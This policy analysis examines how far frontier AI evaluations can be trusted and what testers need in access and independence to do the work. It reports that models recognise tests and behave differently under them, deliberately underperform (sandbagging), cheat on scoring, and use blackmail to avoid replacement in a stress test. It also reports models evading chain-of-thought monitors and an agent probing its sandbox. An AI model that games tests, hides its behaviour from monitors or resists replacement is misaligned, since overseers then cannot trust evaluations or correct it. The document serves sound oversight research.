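This matters for any rule with a numerical threshold. The invented company's model scored 35 percent against a threshold of 25 percent, but its true rate could be above or below the threshold. A legislator who wanted to be sure the model was dangerous before imposing a duty could require the whole interval to be above 25 percent, which would take at least ten successes in twenty runs, while one who wanted to be sure it was safe could require the whole interval to be below 25 percent, which would allow at most one success. With two to nine successes, the result depends on whether the law treats an uncertain case as dangerous or safe, and a statute that gives only the threshold doesn't specify which.

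More runs would narrow the interval, but halving its width takes roughly four times as many, and each attempt on a large simulated network is expensive. The interval hardly matters if the question is whether a model can take over the network at all, because one success shows that it can, and an attacker may be able to try many times.

A result also applies only to the version tested. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in its development) finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. On its own, the rise from three to six could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small counts, gives a p-value of 0.37). But the newer checkpoint also finished a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one had never finished it. A developer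 that tested a model in March and released an improved version under the same name in May could therefore publish a score that was accurate for the March version but not for the one people were using.

### Why failure proves less than success

If a model takes over a network in a well-built test, it has the ability to do so. A model that fails may still have that ability, because it may only have run out of tokens, had poor tools, refused to help or got stuck on something irrelevant.

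Cooling Tower, for example, was meant to test attacks on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first. AISI warned that this failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A regulator who saw only "not completed" might have drawn that conclusion.

Five AISI researchers measured how much the token budget alone can change a score (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger budgets than published tests usually allow, and let the models submit revised answers. The average gains below, in percentage points, come from raising the budget beyond its usual level.

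| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because it is based on only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. Even so, the table shows that no single budget suits every test. On a separate set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their scores were probably below what they could achieve.

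Newer models usually made better use of the larger budgets, so if a statute fixed the token budget for tests in 2026, the tests could increasingly understate what new models can do. This favours the EU's approach of requiring tests to match the "state of the art", though a developer and a regulator may disagree about what that means.

Testers can also give a model more help than an attacker would have. In half of the main runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct and let it try again. With this feedback, the larger budget added 15.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 8.3 points without it. Such feedback is realistic for some cyberattacks, because a hacker learns at once whether a stolen password works, but someone trying to grow a virus may wait days to learn whether a step has worked. The right amount of help therefore depends on the attack,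 and a score is hard to interpret unless the report also states the budget and the feedback.

Even a success can mislead if the task is badly built. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents that found flawed tasks in seven. On one of those benchmarks, an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline-booking tasks. A success demonstrates a capability only if a system without it would have failed. That is a safe assumption for a 32-step attack, which no program could complete by doing nothing, but less safe for a multiple-choice quiz.

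### What does a clean record rule out?

When testers check a model's safeguards and propensities, they look for failures, and developers hope there are none. But even if a model refuses to help with a weapon all 300 times that testers ask, its true failure rate could still be above zero.

If the model fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 percent.

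That bound may be too weak for a product with millions of users. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses has about a 0.3 percent chance of appearing in 300 trials. Over ten million uses, it would appear about 100 times.

| Trials without a failure | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that the trials would reveal a 1-in-100,000 fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 0.01% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.3% |
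| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 95% |

Software can run 300,000 short prompts, but nobody could run that many attacks on a simulated network, each with a 100-million-token budget. Whether a 1 percent bound is good enough also depends on the harm. It might be acceptable if the failure is a rude reply, but not if it is giving a criminal working instructions for a nerve agent.

The 3/*n* bound assumes that each trial is independent. If testers run 30 different requests ten times each, and the model always handles a given request the same way, the 300 trials provide only as much information as 30, and the bound is about 10 percent rather than 1 percent.

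A harder problem is that real uses differ from the tested ones. Users write in other languages, attach long documents and connect the model to tools that the testers never tried. Attackers look for inputs that make the model fail, then share them. Bengio and colleagues mention a study in which rephrasing a harmful request, for instance in the past tense, could get around a model's safety training. Random prompts might trigger a weakness once in 100,000 uses, but people who know the wording may be able to trigger it nearly every time.

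Testers can also search for weaknesses deliberately, and a skilled one may find in an afternoon what 100,000 random prompts would miss. This is the best way to discover a fault, but if the testers find nothing, the 3/*n* rule doesn't apply, because they didn't choose their attempts at random. The result then depends on how skilled they were and how long they tried, so a regulator would learn more from "six specialists found no failures in 400 hours" than from "no failures found".

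### Does a model's knowledge help in a laboratory?

In biology, it is hard to tell from a model's answers what a person could do with them. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. By then, models outperformed experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge. But growing cells takes steady hands and practice as well as knowledge, so a model that scores well on these tests might not make a beginner more dangerous.

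The largest public experiment on this question is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. Everyone worked alone, without a protocol, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

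The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The groups did not differ significantly on any single task either, though 69 percent of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of the other group.

The models may still have helped. Far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected, which left too few successes to compare. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. The AI group also got further in most tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a higher share of its members reached the step.

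Hong and colleagues then pooled the evidence from all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have slightly reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them, but a tenfold increase looks unlikely.

Part of the explanation may be that novices are bad at getting useful answers from a model. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and people in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models also often recommended the wrong DNA sequences, and a beginner may not notice the mistake. A trained biologist might get much more from the same models, but the trial did not test that.

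The trial supports only the fairly narrow claim that models from mid-2025 did not give novices a dramatic advantage at this work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attempt harder, but they also lacked the specialised biology tools that have appeared since. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

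A trial of this kind is also too slow to run before each release. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and the results came out the following February. The eight weeks in the laboratory alone would exceed the 30 days of early government access in President Trump's order, which does not cover biology. Such trials may be most useful for checking whether scores on cheaper written tests predict how novices perform in the laboratory. If they did, a regulator could rely on the written tests with more confidence. So far, the results suggest that written tests overstate how much models help novices.

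### How well do benchmarks measure safety?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring them. Benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat, so they appeal to rule-makers. Bengio and colleagues identify three limits of this kind of testing.

Many benchmarks don't accurately measure the ability they are supposed to measure. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model may find the right option through a shortcut, without being able to produce the answer itself. Good scores also don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use. When researchers trained some models to sound warmer, the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, with errors such as unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. Finally, testers cannot foresee every way in which a model might fail.

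The format of a question can also change a safety score. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models the same questions with and without a list of possible answers. Without the list, the models scored 19.6 points better on questions designed to tempt them into flattering the user and 4.8 points better on questions about social bias, but 9.2 points worse on a general-knowledge test. The scoring also differed, because software could read off a chosen option but another AI model had to judge a free answer. The gaps therefore reflect both the format and the scoring, and do not mean that the models became safer or more dangerous.

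That is still a serious problem for a law with a pass mark. Gringras notes that a model can score 90 percent on the bias test with the list and 99 percent without it. If the pass mark were 95 percent, the model would fail with the list and pass without it, and the law might not specify which version to use.

The software around a model also affects its safety scores. In a separate and much larger experiment, Gringras tested six models inside programs that organise their work. One program split each question into parts, gave them to separate copies of the model and combined the answers, which lowered safety scores by 7.3 points on average. But on the flattery questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. A developer's score for its model may therefore not hold for a product that another firm builds on it. These experiments covered bias, flattery,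 truthfulness and excessive refusals, so they do not show that tests of cyberattacks or weapons knowledge are equally sensitive.

Benchmarks also leave some abilities untested. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used AI models to sort 194,955 benchmark questions by the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice. On average, about 93 percent of the relevant questions in each benchmark concerned false statements or unreliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI research, the abilities most relevant to people losing control of a model.

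The finding rests on questions from only six question-and-answer benchmarks, which are unlikely to measure a model's ability to copy itself to another computer. Measuring such abilities requires tests in which a model acts, and Prandi and colleagues did not include any. Caban nevertheless repeats the result as though it covered every public benchmark. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, a later project, found enough material for a loss-of-control category among 19 public benchmarks.

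That 2026 project used 1,188 test items for four kinds of risk, or about 300 for each. So public tests of loss of control exist, but they are limited.

Caban argues that the effects of weaknesses like these multiply. If the tasks preserve 70 percent of what a test is meant to measure, the simulated setting 80 percent and the scoring 75 percent, the final result preserves at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42 percent. The warning is useful, but Caban acknowledges that the formula is only a rule of thumb. Nobody has a good way to measure these percentages, and some tests avoid one of the problems almost entirely. AISI's network, for instance, leaves little room for disagreement about whether the model reached the end.

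### Can a test show that a hidden objective is absent?

A model might have learned a goal that its developer did not intend and behave well for as long as that serves the goal. Seth and Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs argue that tests of behaviour cannot rule this out, even with better benchmarks, because a model that hides its objective throughout a test leaves the same record as a model that has no such objective.

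They accept that behavioural tests work well for other claims. Testers can show that a model is able to carry out an attack, or that its error rate differs between groups of people by no more than a stated amount. The difficulty arises when a developer claims that something is absent and the model might be concealing it.

The argument holds for a model that conceals its objective perfectly, but it weakens quickly if the model sometimes slips. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and it passes 300 tests. If a model with such an objective would always pass, the chance is still 10 percent. If it had an independent 2 percent chance of revealing the objective in each test, it would pass all 300 only about once in 430 tries, and the chance of a hidden objective would fall to about 0.03 percent. Nobody knows how often a real model would slip, and one that recognises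 tests might not slip during them at all.

Seth and Sankarapu also overstate what the laws require when they write that governance frameworks demand evidence that hidden objectives are absent. Their own appendix treats this as an implicit assumption behind SB 53. The law requires developers to describe and summarise how they assess catastrophic risk, and a developer could comply by admitting that it cannot rule out a hidden objective. But SB 53 counts a model that evades its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, so it still matters what evidence a developer could offer.

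One proposal is to look inside the model, for example with a linear probe, a simple classifier that examines a model's internal activity for signs of, say, deception. In the experiments cited for this proposal, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. That is impressive, but a probe is less useful when deception is rare. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, a sample of 100,000 would contain 100 deceptive responses, and the probe would catch at least 95 of them. It would also flag about 1,000 honest responses, so fewer than one in ten flagged responses would be deceptive.

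A probe built on known examples of deception might also fail to recognise an unfamiliar kind. Seth and Sankarapu agree that these methods are not mature enough to replace behavioural tests, and propose a voluntary trial combining three kinds of internal evidence. They say they would substantially revise their view if, within two or three years, ordinary evaluations routinely detected hidden objectives before release.

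A regulator might reply that the law rarely requires proof that a danger is absent. Aviation authorities approve aircraft that could crash, because they have good evidence that crashes will be rare. On this view, a developer needs a safety case (a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use), and behavioural tests can supply much of the evidence.

Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how aircraft fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet. Neither is true of a frontier model. This is a strong objection to a safety case that relies on a clean test record, because the 3/*n* bound holds only for situations like those in the test.

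A developer can also show that the risk is limited without knowing the model's objectives. If the model cannot carry out a cyberattack even when skilled testers try hard to make it succeed, a hidden objective to carry one out matters much less. This argument depends on testers drawing out the model's full abilities, and it fails if the model deliberately underperforms. It is also ceasing to apply to cyberattacks, because models can now complete attacks on AISI's simulated networks.

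For a model that does have the ability, the developer can assume the model will try to do harm and test the protections around it. Testers instruct the model to get past its monitoring and restrictions, and count how often it succeeds. Each success reveals a weakness that the developer can fix. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such protections can limit risk, but only while they stay in place. A regulator who relied on them would have to check that they were still running after release.

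## Do models behave the same under test as in use?

A law that bases duties on a test result assumes that the model will behave in use much as it did in the test. Engineers can safely assume this about a bridge, because it responds to a load in the same way whether or not it is being inspected. But a language model can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, since the test may not read like a real request, and it may then behave differently.

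| Problem | Tests most affected | Usual effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises the test and changes its behaviour | Propensity and safeguard evaluations | The model looks safer than it is |
| The model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging) | Capability evaluations | The model looks less capable than it is |
| The model exploits the scoring | Capability evaluations | The model looks more capable than it is, unless the testers notice |

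Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. There is much less evidence that models deliberately underperform on tests without being told to.

### Recognising a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, Claude Opus 4.6 would rate the test as more test-like about 89 percent of the time. The weakest models would do so 76 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

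These figures probably overstate what a model would notice unprompted, because the researchers asked it directly. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic. The study measured only whether models could recognise a test, not whether they behaved differently when they did.

An invented example separates the two questions. Suppose a model never enters the payroll server when it suspects a test, but enters it 5 percent of the time otherwise. It suspects a test in 80 percent of tests and 30 percent of real jobs. Testers will see it enter the server in 0.2 × 5 = 1 percent of tests, while in use it will do so in 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 percent of jobs.

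Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *r* of tests and a share *f* of real jobs, and its rate of misconduct is *u* when it is unsuspecting and *a* when it is suspicious. Its rate of misconduct in use then exceeds the tested rate by (*r* − *f*) × (*u* − *a*). If suspicion doesn't affect behaviour, *u* equals *a* and the test is accurate, however well the model recognises it.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

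In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models not to act covertly, for instance by hiding relevant information from the user, and covert actions became much rarer. But in one experimental training run, the rate at which the model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. Covert actions became less common when the researchers altered the models' reasoning to show awareness of a test, and more common when they altered it to show unawareness. Some of the apparent improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests. The rise occurred in a single run and in staged situations, so it does not give a rate for ordinary use.

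In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem studied three openly available models. Qwen3 carried out the requested action in 14.5 percent of cases where it showed awareness of a test and in 46.1 percent of the others. The gaps for the other two models were 22 and 13 percentage points. The comparison is not quite fair because more of the "aware" cases were hypothetical scenarios, which might invite a different response anyway, so Abdelnabi and Salem also changed the models' internal activity directly, a technique called steering. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites their results as evidence that test awareness affects whether a model complies with harmful requests.

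In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo described a similar experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more. Its awareness of being tested may have been holding the misbehaviour back. But the same features may also help a model notice real fraud, in which case suppressing them would make it behave worse outside tests too.

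Models that detect a test do not always become more cautious. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it interpreted a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it interpreted it as a test of its limits. Testers therefore can't correct a safety score by subtracting a fixed amount for test awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also found that detecting a test and changing behaviour in response were only weakly linked in open models, though it examined the behaviour of just one model in depth.

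A staged test may be a poor guide to ordinary use even if the model doesn't realize it is being tested. In a 2025 Anthropic study, models playing an office assistant sometimes used blackmail to avoid being replaced. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes one of the researchers, Lynch, saying that they closed off the model's other options until the harmful one looked best. He added that the model could still have accepted its replacement. His colleague Evan Hubinger stressed that the study was a stress test and did not represent normal usage. The study shows that a model can choose blackmail, but a regulator could not use its blackmail rate to predict how many office assistants will do so.

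### What written reasoning reveals

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intent or awareness of being tested. A line such as "this looks like a test" shows that the model has recognised one, but the absence of such a line is much harder to interpret.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models mentioned a test in fewer than 5 percent of responses under every condition. That experiment tested responses to hints of a user's preferences, so there was less reason to suspect a safety test. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used questions chosen to put a model's honesty under pressure, and at least 93.9 percent of responses from each of its six open models still contained no sign of awareness.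 The internal activity of each model nevertheless distinguished test questions from ordinary ones better than chance. This signal barely predicted which responses would mention a test, and it may partly reflect differences in subject and style, because the test questions came from benchmarks and the ordinary ones from real chats.

A model can also keep behaving differently in tests after its reasoning stops mentioning them. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a harmless programming habit more often in tests than in use. They then regenerated parts of the main model's reasoning until they detected no mention of a test. The habit was still 7 percentage points more common in tests, and the gap was 65 points in a smaller replication with another model. Because the researchers trained this difference into the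 models, the experiment shows that it can persist when the reasoning doesn't mention tests, but not how often it arises without such training.

The newest evidence concerns OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Forkast reports that Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of samples when the model reasoned at length. This figure is not directly comparable with the 20.6 percent from 2025 because the models and tests were different. Forkast also reports that when testers told Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that saw only the model's reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the cases it should have caught, compared with nearly all of them for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

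In its safety overview, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions, but said the finding rests largely on tests that instruct the model to evade monitoring. It also said Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall, though this comparison also comes from tests. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and to advise readers to weigh the clean results alongside the findings on awareness and the limits of monitoring.

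### Deliberate underperformance

By 2024, researchers had shown that they could prompt or train a model to hide a particular ability while performing normally on other tasks. In its December 2025 Frontier AI Trends Report, AISI found that newer models could also deliberately underperform when told to, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). AISI had not seen them do so spontaneously, which is reassuring only if it would probably have noticed.

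*Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a contest between two teams at AISI. One team trained five models, some to underperform on tests and others to act as decoys. The other team used ten methods to work out which were which.

Reading the models' answers and prompting them to confess both failed. Linear probes of the models' internal activity did better at first, but the decoys' odd habits later set off false alarms. Training a model a little further on correct solutions from the test itself worked best, and a single example restored full performance in every case. However, the honest models also improved, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

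That defect matters little to a regulator who only wants to know what a model can do, because the extra training reveals the ability either way. The method is less useful for open-ended tasks, where nobody can write a perfect solution to train on. It also requires permission to train the model. The contest may exaggerate how hard sandbagging is to detect, because AISI's models had been trained to underperform in response to a trigger. A model that sandbagged without such training would have to work out when to do so, and might leave more traces in its reasoning.

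### Exploiting the scoring

Models exploit scoring much more openly. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of frontier models, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

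METR detected more cheating in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The model exploited faults in the tests or used methods that the rules prohibited. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
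| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. If a statute required stronger safeguards at a time horizon of 40 hours, the duty would apply under two of these methods but not under METR's usual one. None of the three methods is clearly right, because a model that cheats on a task has not shown that it can do the work, but might have done it honestly without the shortcut.

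METR considered none of the figures robust. It still used the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors in software and research work. An evaluator can therefore reach a useful conclusion when its main measurement fails, but that conclusion depends more on the developer's own data.

AISI found the same problem in its cybersecurity tests. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, it reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to break the rules without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* counts five models and puts GPT-5.4's cheating rate at 14.1 percent. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, which suggests that how a company trains its models also matters.

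When AISI asked the models about their behaviour, they did not reliably admit to trying to cheat, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI now reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a score, and believes no undetected cheating has inflated its results. This review works for now, but it takes time, and AISI warns that it may become less effective as models improve. AISI doesn't claim that the models intended to deceive anyone, since some may have misunderstood the rules.

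### More realistic tests

The most direct way to address evaluation awareness is to make tests look more like real work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They made the setting so realistic that the four models could barely distinguish the test from real use.

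This shows that realistic tests are possible, at least for coding, where real examples are plentiful. They are harder to build for rare events such as an attempted coup or a biological attack. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was, so adding convincing emails and file names may not help if nobody would really assign the task.

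An agent that can explore its surroundings may also find clues that its testers overlooked. In April 2026, AISI let an AI agent investigate the sealed environment it was running in. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. AISI had set out to learn what an agent could discover, so the agent was not gaming a test.

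### Looking inside the model

Testers can also measure a model's internal awareness of being tested, or suppress that awareness and run the test again, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. If the model then misbehaves more, they know not to trust the original score. This approach has exposed problems that ordinary tests missed and is one of the more useful responses so far.

Steering doesn't yet give a reliable corrected score. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering could damage a model's answers, and Qwen3-32B sometimes returned nothing. Suppressing one internal signal may also leave others in place. Outside testers often lack the access these methods require.

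### Comparison with real use

Developers can build tests from real conversations instead of invented scenarios. In a method that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025, the developer removes the last answer from a past conversation with a user and has the new model write a replacement. Because the request is real, it contains fewer clues that the model is being tested.

A replayed conversation still contains some clues that it is a test, because another model wrote the earlier answers. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine of the final messages, but the original model's style still affected whether the conversation looked like a test. The method also suits conversations better than agents, because a developer can safely replay a question about tax but cannot let an untested model repeat a bank transfer to see whether it steals the money.

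The remaining option is to monitor the model in use and compare its behavior with the test results. METR credited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol with uncovering relevant incidents. METR was somewhat reassured that the model's misconduct was fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. But it added that it could become more worried if a later model seemed to misbehave much less, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. Monitoring can correct a misleading test result, but public use can be monitored only after release.

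### When the developer prepares for the test

A developer can also make a test misleading. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

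Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI developer could produce a similar result by accident. If the developer rewards good behaviour in training scenarios that resemble the official test, the model may learn to behave well only in scenarios like those. The model would then pass the test, and the developer might believe it was safe.

Developers can also choose which version of a model to submit for testing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular public ranking before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each take a test once, luck alone will lift the best score about two standard deviations above the true level, so a regulator who sees only that score will overrate the model.

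The questions or answers from public tests may end up in a model's training data. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen test material in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, so memorization probably does not explain its advantage. But the new test has only 20 tasks, and OpenAI both wrote it and trained the model.

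Volkswagen's emissions fraud came to light after researchers at West Virginia University measured exhaust on ordinary roads, a method the company's software was not built to detect. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a test by someone whose methods the developer doesn't know. The classified cyber test under President Trump's June 2026 order is one attempt at such a test. Developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen, so secrecy is a good defence against deliberate preparation. It is less effective against evaluation awareness, because a model may detect an unfamiliar test from its general style.

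A secret test can also stop being secret after one use, because the developer may be able to read any questions that testers send through its servers. While the test does stay secret, the developer can't point out mistakes in it. AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity task, making it impossible to solve. The model it was testing kept trying to cheat until it set off a security alert in AISI's own systems. A developer that received only the score would have seen a failure and could not have known that the test was at fault.

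## Who should do the testing, and with what access and independence?

A developer knows its own model best but has the most to lose from a bad result. Outsiders have less reason to hide a danger, but they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and many depend on developers for income. The table compares the developer with three kinds of outsider.

| | Developer | Evaluator that the developer hires | Evaluator that a public body assigns and pays | Government institute |
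|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows how it trained the model and where earlier versions failed | Specialists who can compare several companies' models | The same specialists, if the public body matches them well | Varies with recruitment; can draw on classified knowledge |
| Access | Complete | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the law requires | Voluntary in the US and Britain; compulsory in the EU |
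| Independence | None | Weak, because the developer can hire someone else next time | Stronger, if the public body is itself independent | Free of developers' money but exposed to politicians |
| Capacity | Large | A small field of organisations | The same small field | As large as its budget |
| Power to publish | Chooses what to release | Depends on the contract | The law can guarantee it | Its political superiors can stop it |

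None of the American frontier AI laws has a public body assign evaluators. EU law comes closer, because the European Commission can appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf.

Developers will run most tests whatever the law requires, since they can test a model every day during training and fix the problems they find. But relying on developers alone is dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

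### What a tester can see

Suppose the invented company with the mock office network hires an outside team, which asks the model to attack the network and gets a refusal. If the team can only type requests and read replies, it can't tell whether the model lacks the skill, learned in training to refuse, or never received the request because a separate filter blocked it. The difference matters because a thief who copied the model's weights could run it without the filter.

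Security researchers call this black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that it limits testers in several ways. A model accepts too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers have to guess which ones to use and may miss a fault that only an unusual input triggers. They can't study the model and its filters separately. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

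Grey-box access also lets testers see some internal data, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets them see the whole model, including its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while handling a request), and train it further. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to information about how the developer built and deployed the model, such as its code, training data and internal test results.

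*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests are a good place to start because they work on any kind of model, provide direct evidence about the system under audit, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. But the paper claims that their results are "guaranteed" to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That is too strong for a language model, which may detect the test and behave differently, and whose developer can change its filters the next day.

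The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more than the minimum, and the answer depends on the claim.

| What the tester gets | A claim this can support | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | The model on sale completed the attack | If it refused, it may still have the ability |
| Documents, logs and interviews | The company ran twenty attempts and reported all of them | The company may have withheld some records |
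| The model with safeguards removed | Skilled testers could not get the model to complete the attack | The model may have underperformed deliberately |
| Weights and activations, with permission to retrain | Further training did not reveal a hidden ability | The model may still have a hidden objective |

Testing a model without its safeguards greatly improves a capability evaluation, and the developer can allow it without handing over the weights. Access to the developer's documents is just as useful, because they can show an outside team which dangers the developer has already found and which it never tested for.

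Testers with white-box access can compute which changes to a prompt would most increase the chance of a harmful answer, while black-box testers have to try one wording after another. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which several teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objective. Teams with tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team that had no access to the training data. Only one team had the weaker access, so the experiment illustrates the advantage but doesn't reliably measure its size.

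Developers reasonably object to white-box access because weights are among their most valuable secrets and a leak could not be undone. Google went further in 2021, telling the European Union that there would "always be better methods" than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. They propose letting auditors run any analysis on the developer's machines without being able to copy the weights, which would allow nearly everything that full access does.

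A secure system can also help keep test questions secret from the developer. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and UK AISI have tried software of this kind, called PySyft, on specialised Nvidia hardware that protects both the model and the test. So far they have used it only on small, non-commercial systems.

### How much confidence an audit gives

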